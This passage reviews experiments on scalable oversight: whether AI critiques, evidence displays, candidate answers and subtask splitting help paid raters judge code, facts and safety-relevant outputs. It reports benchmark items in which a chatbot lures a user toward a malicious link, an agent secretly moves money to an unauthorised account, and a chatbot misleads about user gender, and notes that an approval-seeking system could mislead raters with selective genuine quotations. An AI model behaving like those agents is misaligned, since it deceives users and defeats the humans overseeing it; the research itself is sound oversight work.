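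The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

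McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why, and give three main reasons, in order of importance. Contractors made fewer comments without AI help, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

Short reviews are a problem of effort and attention, which a critic can fix even for a reviewer who is able to judge each comment. Missing knowledge is closer to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. A critic can point out a bug that the reviewer doesn't know enough to find, but the reviewer may not know enough to confirm it either. Since short reviews mattered most, much of the critic's lead over the contractors is weak evidence about whether people can judge work that is beyond them.

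### What people added to the critic

The researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft to test how the two worked together. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but rarely added new ones.

With this help, contractors caught more of the serious problems than they did alone, but no more than CriticGPT did by itself. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than contractors working alone. OpenAI could also have reduced CriticGPT's false complaints by shortening its critiques, but CriticGPT would then have caught fewer real bugs. At the same rate of false complaints, contractors working with CriticGPT caught more serious problems than CriticGPT alone.

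The contractors therefore only partly met the added-value bar. They rejected false objections to sound code, which is useful because OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that invented bugs sometimes led its trainers to mislabel answers. But with the critic's help, they did not catch a larger share of real bugs than the critic did alone. If the critic missed a bug, the contractors usually missed it too, so how long this arrangement works depends on whether the critic keeps up with the model that writes the code.

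OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, on code where an earlier rater had found a natural ChatGPT error. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the unassisted human ones slightly more often, 63% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the results give no sign that human editing made the critiques more convincing.

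Both sets of code also leave out an important kind of error, the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself and people overlook. People had planted the bugs in one set and had already caught those in the other. To look for such errors, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it raised a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The gap overstates the benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism.

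In the hardest test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem passed the official tests, without running any code. Critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power, since they had sampled many solutions to get convincing wrong ones but only one critique of each. They also used an early critic without the search step. Still, of all their experiments, this one came closest to testing whether critiques help people judge work they find hard to judge.

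### Looking where the critic points

A critique can also draw attention away from flaws it does not mention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. The developers worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem and was presented as AI-written.

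The developers with GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it raised. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. Neither they nor the developers with the complete list saved time, because both groups still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Developers working without an AI review commented on widely varying parts of a program, while those who started from one mostly kept to the lines it had flagged. Having several reviewers usually helps partly because each looks in different places, but if they all start from the same critique, they are likely to miss the same problems it does. The study was small, and most of the planted problems made code harder to maintain rather than incorrect, so it could have missed a modest gain in finding serious bugs.

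*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs. OpenAI says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The team deliberately let the new reviewer miss some real problems in return for fewer false alarms, since engineers tend to bypass a tool that wastes their time.

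Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many are useful, but it does not show how many bugs the reviewer misses or whether engineers now find fewer by themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. That mistake does more harm if the reviewer withholds comments to avoid false alarms.

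### Few tests with people since

Very few experiments from 2025 or 2026 measure whether people judge AI output more accurately when they have AI critiques. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relies on the 2024 experiment by Tufano and colleagues for evidence about how AI reviews affect human reviewers. Other recent work addresses different questions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports which kind of AI review developers at a Swedish company preferred. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference, which the organisers evaluated with a survey and by testing whether the AI found errors they had planted in papers. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model describes videos and trained people write the critiques.

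The most relevant exception is *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025). It tested 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, on hard mathematics and English questions from Chinese exams. They answered without help, with two AI answers to read, or with two AI answers and two AI critiques of those answers. The models were a small and a large version of Qwen2.5.

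| | Person alone | With AI answers | With AI answers and critiques | AI given the same answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.1% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with tests of 64 questions, in which case the largest gain was five questions and the loss was two. People with critiques beat the AI in three of the four rows, which is some evidence of added value, but those margins are also small.

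The researchers also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's answers sometimes conflicted, which can help a critic and a reader find errors. The study therefore left out the questions where oversight most needs help, which are those the model gets wrong every time.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial in which four people rated a research paper from one shared AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The smaller spread may reflect the same narrowing of attention that Tufano and colleagues saw, but four ratings cannot establish much, and nobody knows which set was more accurate.

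### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most of these experiments that have an answer key score only whether the evaluator's verdict is correct, so an evaluator can get credit for rejecting a flawed answer because of a mistaken objection. An evaluator who rejects answers for bad reasons will eventually reject sound ones too, and cannot tell anyone what to fix. The GPT-3.5 experiment had a similar problem, because people often reached the right answer without catching the model's mistake.

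Asking people to name the error is a stricter test, but researchers can score the answers only if they know what the error is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and Lojban, with experts' labels showing which solutions are flawed and, in most of the sets, what is wrong with them. They scored the verdicts of AI models and some human experts, and checked whether the errors they identified matched the labels.

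A model can be good at recognizing that a solution is flawed but less good at locating the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the first error.

The task in one of the coding sets is close to that of an evaluator who receives a critique. Each item pairs a program with an argument that the program is right or wrong, and the task is to judge whether the argument is sound. The verdict score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and both missed flaws and false alarms lower it.

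| | Expert's verdict | Expert names the error | Best model's verdict | Best model names the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.55 | 34% | 0.94 | 80% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.89 | 60% | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | – | 26% | – | 40% |

Programmers were good at telling whether an argument had reached the right verdict, but much worse at explaining what was wrong with a bad argument. They did worst when a bad argument happened to reach the right verdict. A reviewer is in the same position when a critic objects to a faulty program for the wrong reason. This suggests that critiques are not as easy to check as assumed, even for experts.

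The human scores are rough, since a single clinician provided the medical ones and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Experts also often disagreed about what was wrong with the arguments in the last row, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. *FindTheFlaws* did not test people with AI help, but someone could use its labels to do so.

Labels can also be wrong. Sabry (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, re-examined an earlier finding that AI reviewers reject many more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code. The software used to label programs from one benchmark had never run the benchmark's tests. By the original labels, Sabry's AI reviewers rejected 20.3% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix them. With corrected labels, the rate was 5.9%, compared with 3.7% when they gave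 only a verdict. Many of the apparent false alarms were real bugs that the original labels had missed.

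## Paid raters checking facts with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can give the evaluator a conclusion to accept or reject, as a critique does, or it can gather the relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these kinds of help by paying people online to check facts. They also tried giving the raters only the items on which the AI was unsure, and they repeated the comparison after the raters had gained practice.

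### The sentences and the AI fact-checker

Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, described the set-up as a kind of sandwich, in which the AI was better at checking facts than the paid raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. Her team chose fact-checking because people already find it hard and because its answers are less subjective than judgements of quality.

The raters judged 1,918 individual sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then named Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical item, they had to decide whether phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people with special training in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

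The researchers recruited the raters from Prolific and selected them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters could search the web. They could also answer "can't confidently assess", but the researchers counted that answer as wrong.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on examples written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each, picked out quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, and a program threw out any run with a formatting fault, such as a quotation that did not match the search results word for word. The AI's answer was the most common verdict among the remaining runs, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from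 50% to 100%.

Below, "the AI" means this fact-checker. It makes an error when it passes a false sentence or rejects a true one.

### Sending people the doubtful sentences

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a single rater on 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of several raters raised the raters' accuracy to 80.6%.

But when the AI was less confident, its accuracy fell faster than the raters'. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's on all the others. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, significantly more often than the AI alone (p = 0.012).

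The gain is about 30 sentences out of 1,918, but it meets the added-value bar, even without any help for the raters. The raters were no better at fact-checking than before. They improved on the AI because they answered only where it was weak. The rule uses the AI's confidence to find those sentences, so it works only if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy, as it was here.

The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it worked best on these sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI, and cut-offs close to 0.62 worked best in a later round with new human ratings. But that round used the same sentences and AI confidence scores, so it did not test the rule on new material.

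The rule also left the AI's confident errors uncorrected. Based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences, and the other 125 were on sentences it judged with more confidence. Even with perfect raters, the combination could have reached only about 93.5% accuracy. Shi and colleagues recommend testing new forms of help on confidently wrong answers like these.

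### Evidence with and without a verdict

It was not obvious that the AI could help people with sentences on which it did worse than they did. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- search results, meaning the AI's search queries with links and short extracts from the pages it found
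- evidence, a numbered list of the quotations the AI had selected
- reasoning, which broke the sentence into claims and explained how the quotations bore on each
- verdicts on the sentence and, where the display included reasoning, on each claim
- confidence, for example "low (65%)"

Eight groups saw various combinations of these. The ninth saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, which amounts to a single-turn debate. Every display included a warning that the information might be misleading.

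The results below are for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. The researchers do not report the figure marked "about", which is estimated from the other figures.

| Help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

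Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, so it is not very strong evidence on its own. There is stronger evidence that accuracy improved on sentences where the AI was right (p = 0.009).

Adding reasoning and verdicts made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their correction rate fell significantly. The same happened when the display also included the AI's confidence, and when it showed only the overall verdict and the confidence. A verdict shown alone did not significantly lower the correction rate. People seem to have followed a verdict too readily when something else on the screen supported it, even if it was only a confidence number.

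The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on 111. At the rates in the table, an unaided rater would correct 68 of its errors and overturn 49 of its right verdicts, while a rater with evidence would correct 71 and overturn 35. Nearly all the benefit of evidence therefore came from overturning fewer right verdicts, and it made little difference to how many errors raters caught. A rater also given reasoning and verdicts would overturn only 24 right verdicts but correct only about 50 errors.

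The best display therefore depends on which items raters see. If the rates in the table held for all items, adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence would give higher overall accuracy than evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of items. It was right on 87.7% of the full set. The rates would certainly shift on easier sentences, but a company that compared displays by average accuracy on all its data could easily choose the one that made raters miss the most errors.

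Two things might explain why evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong. First, Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of its research, so the wrong verdicts may include cases where the AI found the right page but misread it. A person who read the quotation could do better in those cases. Second, people may think harder when they aren't given a conclusion.

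But the AI chose which quotations the raters saw. The output they were shown came from a run that had reached the AI's overall verdict, so the quotations could lean towards that verdict. Checking that quotations are word for word rules out invented text, but not a selection that leaves out the other side. The AI in this experiment was not trying to deceive anyone, but a system seeking approval could mislead people with genuine quotations.

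Neither the debate nor the search results alone detectably changed accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. The debate group scored 64.9% overall, slightly below the unaided group. This was a poor test of debate. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, and the debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored it. The debate also had only one turn, so neither side could answer the other.

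The researchers also offered some groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised the correction rate from about 61% to 67% (p = 0.049) but did not significantly raise overall accuracy. Raters given reasoning and verdicts still corrected significantly fewer errors than unaided raters with the same bonus. Raters given evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unaided raters (72.4% against 68.9%). Extra effort may therefore provide some of the same benefit as evidence.

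### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already reported much the same pattern from a smaller experiment. In it, 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claim. Three groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages from an automatic search, a short explanation by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) based on those passages, or both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false.

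| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with passages were right 73% of the time and people with explanations 74%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. Explanations were also quicker, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people with explanations corrected only 35% of ChatGPT's errors, fewer than people with no help.

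ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, so neither kind of help met the added-value bar. Without routing, people had to judge every claim, including the many that ChatGPT got right. Jain and colleagues' raters had the same difficulty on the full set of sentences, and even those with help did not beat the AI.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim said that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then stated that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. Anyone could catch that error without knowing who Hughes was, but as with the GPT-3.5 chatbot, this check works only as long as the model contradicts itself.

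Showing the passages next to the explanation did not solve the problem. The correction rate was 43%, compared with 54% for passages alone, although with 16 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. People who saw both took as long as those who saw only the passages, so they did spend time on the passages. Showing arguments for both answers reduced over-reliance, but it also made people reject more right answers because they had to choose between two plausible texts.

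A larger experiment supports the distinction between explanations and evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people prepared answers to difficult factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Everyone saw the model's answer, so sources can reduce over-reliance even when people see the model's verdict.

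In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or call for more research, with two evidence documents one click away. They accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either rate. This need not conflict with the Google DeepMind result, because even the people without explanations saw a verdict and a confidence score, the kind of display that caused over-reliance there. Nobody worked without the AI, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better alone.

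The study by Warren and colleagues shows that people check sources more often when it is convenient. They report that in earlier studies, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on links to sources. In their own study, where the documents opened on the same page, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. That figure was 83% among people who saw no explanation, and 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Many people apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for reading the evidence, which is a problem if the explanation is wrong.

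### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues needed several ratings per sentence to combine evidence with routing, so they reran the evidence display and opened it to all previous participants. The raters' majority verdict was correct for 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study. This was significantly higher than the 89.3% for unaided raters (p = 0.001), but the unaided ratings came from the first wave, when fewer people had practised.

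A third wave makes it possible to separate the assistant's effect from the raters' own improvement. Unaided raters now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second. With routing, accuracy was 90.3% using the majority verdicts of unaided raters and 90.5% using those of raters who had evidence. When both groups had practised and worked in the same period, **evidence added 0.2 points instead of two**. Most of the rise to 91.3% may therefore have come from the raters, not their assistant.

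Showing these raters everything (evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence) lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, significantly below the 74.1% of those who worked alone (p = 0.004). In the second wave, the same display had made no clear difference to overall accuracy, because people's gains elsewhere offset their losses on the AI's errors. Better raters had less to gain from the AI's correct verdicts but could lose just as much from its wrong ones.

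Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. That is plausible, but the waves compare groups of raters rather than tracking individuals, so weaker raters dropping out may also have contributed. Majority votes improved less clearly than single ratings. Their accuracy was 85.8% in the third wave, but the researchers give the first wave's figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. The later waves also had different numbers of ratings per sentence, which affects how much a majority vote helps.

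### A levelling effect among evaluators

These results resemble the levelling effect in the productivity studies, including the one on support agents, but here the task was judging. On the doubtful sentences, inexperienced raters with evidence scored 73.3%, about the same as practised raters without it. The practised raters gained little or nothing from evidence.

Copying the AI could explain the gains in much of the office work, but it cannot explain the raters' gain, because the AI was less accurate than the novices on the doubtful sentences. The quotations must have helped in some other way. Perhaps they led raters to pages they would not have found, or reduced the searching enough that they read more carefully. The quotations may also have made raters more willing to give a verdict, which would raise the score even without better judgement because "can't confidently assess" counted as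 wrong.

Copying the AI does fit the practised raters' drop in accuracy. If they had followed the AI on 30% of the doubtful sentences and otherwise answered as before, their accuracy would have fallen from 74.1% to 70.0%, the same drop the researchers found with the full display.

This is more encouraging for oversight than the levelling seen in office work, because the assisted novices became better judges without becoming more likely to accept the AI's errors. But they caught up with practised raters only in average accuracy, and the published figures do not show whether practised raters corrected more of the AI's errors, as experienced doctors and programmers often did. The comparison also spans two waves, whereas a proper test of levelling would give weak and strong raters the same help at the same time and compare their correction rates.

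If practice helps raters as much as evidence does, an organisation might do better to train its raters than to build them an assistant. Evidence displays also slowed raters considerably, so each use costs money, whereas the benefit of practice lasts as long as the rater stays. But assistance and practice may interfere with each other. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing them with an AI. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The Google DeepMind raters improved over time, but they worked both with and without assistance, so the study cannot show which kind of practice helped them.

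Single factual sentences are also unusually well suited to this kind of help, because somebody has often published the answer, a quotation of a few lines may settle the matter, and an untrained person can usually see whether it does. The help still depends on finding the right evidence. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims, and both ChatGPT and the people did worse on those. An evaluator judging an original proof or an agent's plan may find no page that settles the question, and the AI might then have to create the evidence, for example by writing a test that the evaluator can run. Attempts to use assistance and routing on a wider range of tasks, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and by Shi and colleagues, have had less success. However, Shi and colleagues tested other forms of help and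 still consider evidence a promising place to start.

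## Raters judging safety-relevant AI outputs

People who oversee AI also have to judge whether an agent sabotaged its task, whether a chatbot misled its user, or which of two replies is better. A quotation from the web rarely settles such questions. Two projects in 2026 tested assistance and routing on a wider range of tasks, including several from safety testing. In both, assistance mostly moved people's answers closer to the AI's, and routing added little.

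### Two suggestions where the AI is unsure

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu et al.) used 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets covering expert knowledge, web searches, long stories, logic puzzles and deception. In the deception sets, raters read a conversation or a log of an agent's work and decided whether the AI had behaved suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's answer.

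The 420 raters were paid online workers with experience evaluating AI. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so "unaided" here means only that they worked without the study's own assistant. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

The researchers offered help only on the questions where the AI was least confident. Raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 such questions, this raised the accuracy of single raters from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was much smaller when three raters voted, with majority accuracy rising from 35.2% to 38.5%.

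About two-thirds of the single raters' gain came from questions the AI got right, and the rest could be due to chance. Raters adopted one of the AI's two suggestions 77% of the time when the AI's answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, raters who adopted a suggestion were still right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct, while those who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time.

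Xu and colleagues read through the questions to see when suggestions helped. Suggestions seemed most useful when they were easy to check, such as advice on what to look for in a long story. They did harm on tedious questions, such as long chains of nested true-or-false statements. A careful person could work these out, but raters were tempted to accept the AI's answer instead.

### Subtasks that lose the question

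In the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest (about one in five) to the rater. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This should focus raters' effort on the parts that are hard for the AI.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* says in its introduction that both kinds of help improve accuracy, but in its results single raters scored 26.3% with subtasks, slightly below the 28.4% they scored without help. Subtasks did help on questions made up of separate parts. With them, the majority vote was right on 10 of 16 questions about long stories, up from six, and on 11 of 20 factual searches, up from nine. On graduate-level science questions, it was right on one of 12, down from six.

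The subtask method did worst on the 17 deception questions, getting none right. Unaided raters got nine right, and guessing would have got about half. In one conversation, a chatbot posing as a tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away, and none covered whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the AI confidently answered all of them itself, so the rater had nothing to do.

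### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues adapted both methods for a larger test. In July and August 2026 they collected judgements on 3,957 items from eight sets, chosen after a review of more than forty. Raters judged whether statements about a culture were true, which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, and whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. Raters also looked for deceptive messages and for sabotage by agents, decided when it is right to treat groups of people differently, and answered reasoning puzzles and factual questions.

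The researchers wanted tasks on which neither people nor models were close to perfect, and rejected sets where a trial model scored 70% or more. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how good the models are in general.

In total, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements. Every item received three unaided judgements and three with each kind of help. Unless stated otherwise, the results use the most common answer among the three raters.

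In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence in each, to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer.

In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank. It then split any unresolved parts again or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. To prevent a repeat of the gardening problem, Gemini had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it.

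### Similar totals, fewer corrections

Overall accuracy changed little with help, from 62.5% without it to 61.7% with three candidates and 64.5% with subtasks. But the correction rate on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidates, and the rate on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right shows how the totals hid this. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. The unaided raters' total was therefore

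65.3% × 0.763 + 34.7% × 0.367 = 49.8% + 12.7% = 62.5%

and with three candidates it was

65.3% × 0.836 + 34.7% × 0.206 = 54.6% + 7.1% = 61.7%

With help, the raters agreed with more of Sonnet's right answers, which almost made up for the errors they no longer caught. Of the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, they corrected about 500 without help and 280 with it. The same calculation works for Gemini, which was right on 63.4% of items. Every figure in the table is a share of all items, and small gaps are due to rounding.

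| | AI right, rater right | AI wrong, rater right | Rater's total | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| With Sonnet's three candidates | 54.6% | 7.1% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 49.2% | 13.2% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 56.5% | 8.0% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

Raters with subtasks scored 1.6 points higher than Gemini alone on the 3,163 held-out items. That is more than chance would explain, so this kind of help passes the added-value bar. They beat Gemini because they overturned only half as many of its right answers as before, even though they caught fewer of its errors.

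### Did raters follow wrong advice less than right advice?

In the "following" model used earlier for office work, a person adopts the AI's answer on the same share of items whether the AI is right or wrong. Raters who could tell good advice from bad would follow the AI less often when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues do not report how often raters followed right and wrong advice, but their figures allow a rough calculation.

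Unaided raters missed 23.7% of the items that Sonnet got right. Candidates cut this by 7.3 percentage points, which is what we would expect if raters had followed Sonnet on 31% of the items they would otherwise have missed. The correction rate fell by 44% on the items that Sonnet got wrong, which implies that raters followed Sonnet on 44% of the items they would otherwise have corrected.

| | Share followed where the AI was right | Share followed where the AI was wrong |
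|---|---|---|
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 31% | 44% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 51% | 40% |

By this estimate, raters with candidates followed wrong advice more than right advice. Raters with subtasks were slightly more selective, but still followed Gemini on two-fifths of the items it got wrong.

The shares are rough because they are based on majority votes of three raters, which can exaggerate a change. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question that the AI gets wrong, and then starts following the AI 30% of the time. The chance of a correct majority falls from 35% to 19%, so the raters appear to follow the AI on 46% of items.

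Results for single raters, which weight the eight sets equally, provide a partial check on the table. They imply that raters followed the AI on 29% of its right answers with candidates and 50% with subtasks, close to the shares in the table. Where the AI was wrong, single raters lost 12.6 points with candidates and 10.8 with subtasks. Those losses fit the table's pattern if unaided single raters corrected between 22% and 44% of the errors, a range that includes the three-person rates.

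The models' own answers in this comparison also came from separate runs, so they sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. This matters most for two of the sets, where the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants could not. Sonnet might answer a question correctly with a search, then offer wrong candidates when assisting raters without one. Raters who followed those candidates would seem to have rejected Sonnet's right answer, so the 31% is probably too low.

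### How help misled people

Offering alternatives did little to protect raters from the model's first choice. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right candidate on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about users' preferences, even though both tasks have just two possible answers. Raters did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its answer plausible for the same reasons Sonnet did, or Sonnet may have argued for it better.

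In one deception item, a chatbot gave health statistics that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which matched the answer key. Sonnet suggested two candidate answers, the correct one and "not deceptive", the latter on the grounds that the chatbot had truthfully said what it didn't know. Two of the three raters who saw both candidates chose the wrong one.

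Raters often had little to work out for themselves in the subtasks. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing a chain of the model's conclusions.

Such a chain can seem like independent support. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the combined advice more, although that advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change people's decisions.

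Subtasks can also produce errors that the model did not make. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a film producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but raters saw only the subtasks. The three subtasks each started from a different name that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

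### Results by task

The table gives accuracy on the 3,163 test items.

| Task | Items | Raters alone | With candidates | Sonnet alone | With subtasks | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Unsafe robot plans | 511 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 78.3% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Users' preferred replies | 412 | 46.1% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
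| Deceptive messages | 371 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual search | 240 | 80.4% | 53.3% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 89.2% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 41.6% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Sabotage by agents | 106 | about 61% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Bias and fairness | 58 | 37.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The largest gains were on bias and fairness, where unaided raters did badly and both models did much better. Raters with subtasks got exactly the same score as Gemini alone, so they would have scored the same by accepting all its answers.

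Raters wrongly approved 10.3% of the detailed unsafe robot plans when they worked alone, 18.8% with candidates and 15.1% with subtasks. They also approved more of the safe plans with assistance, so overall accuracy barely changed. Their unaided judgement was particularly useful on robot plans, since on one group of tasks they refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted.

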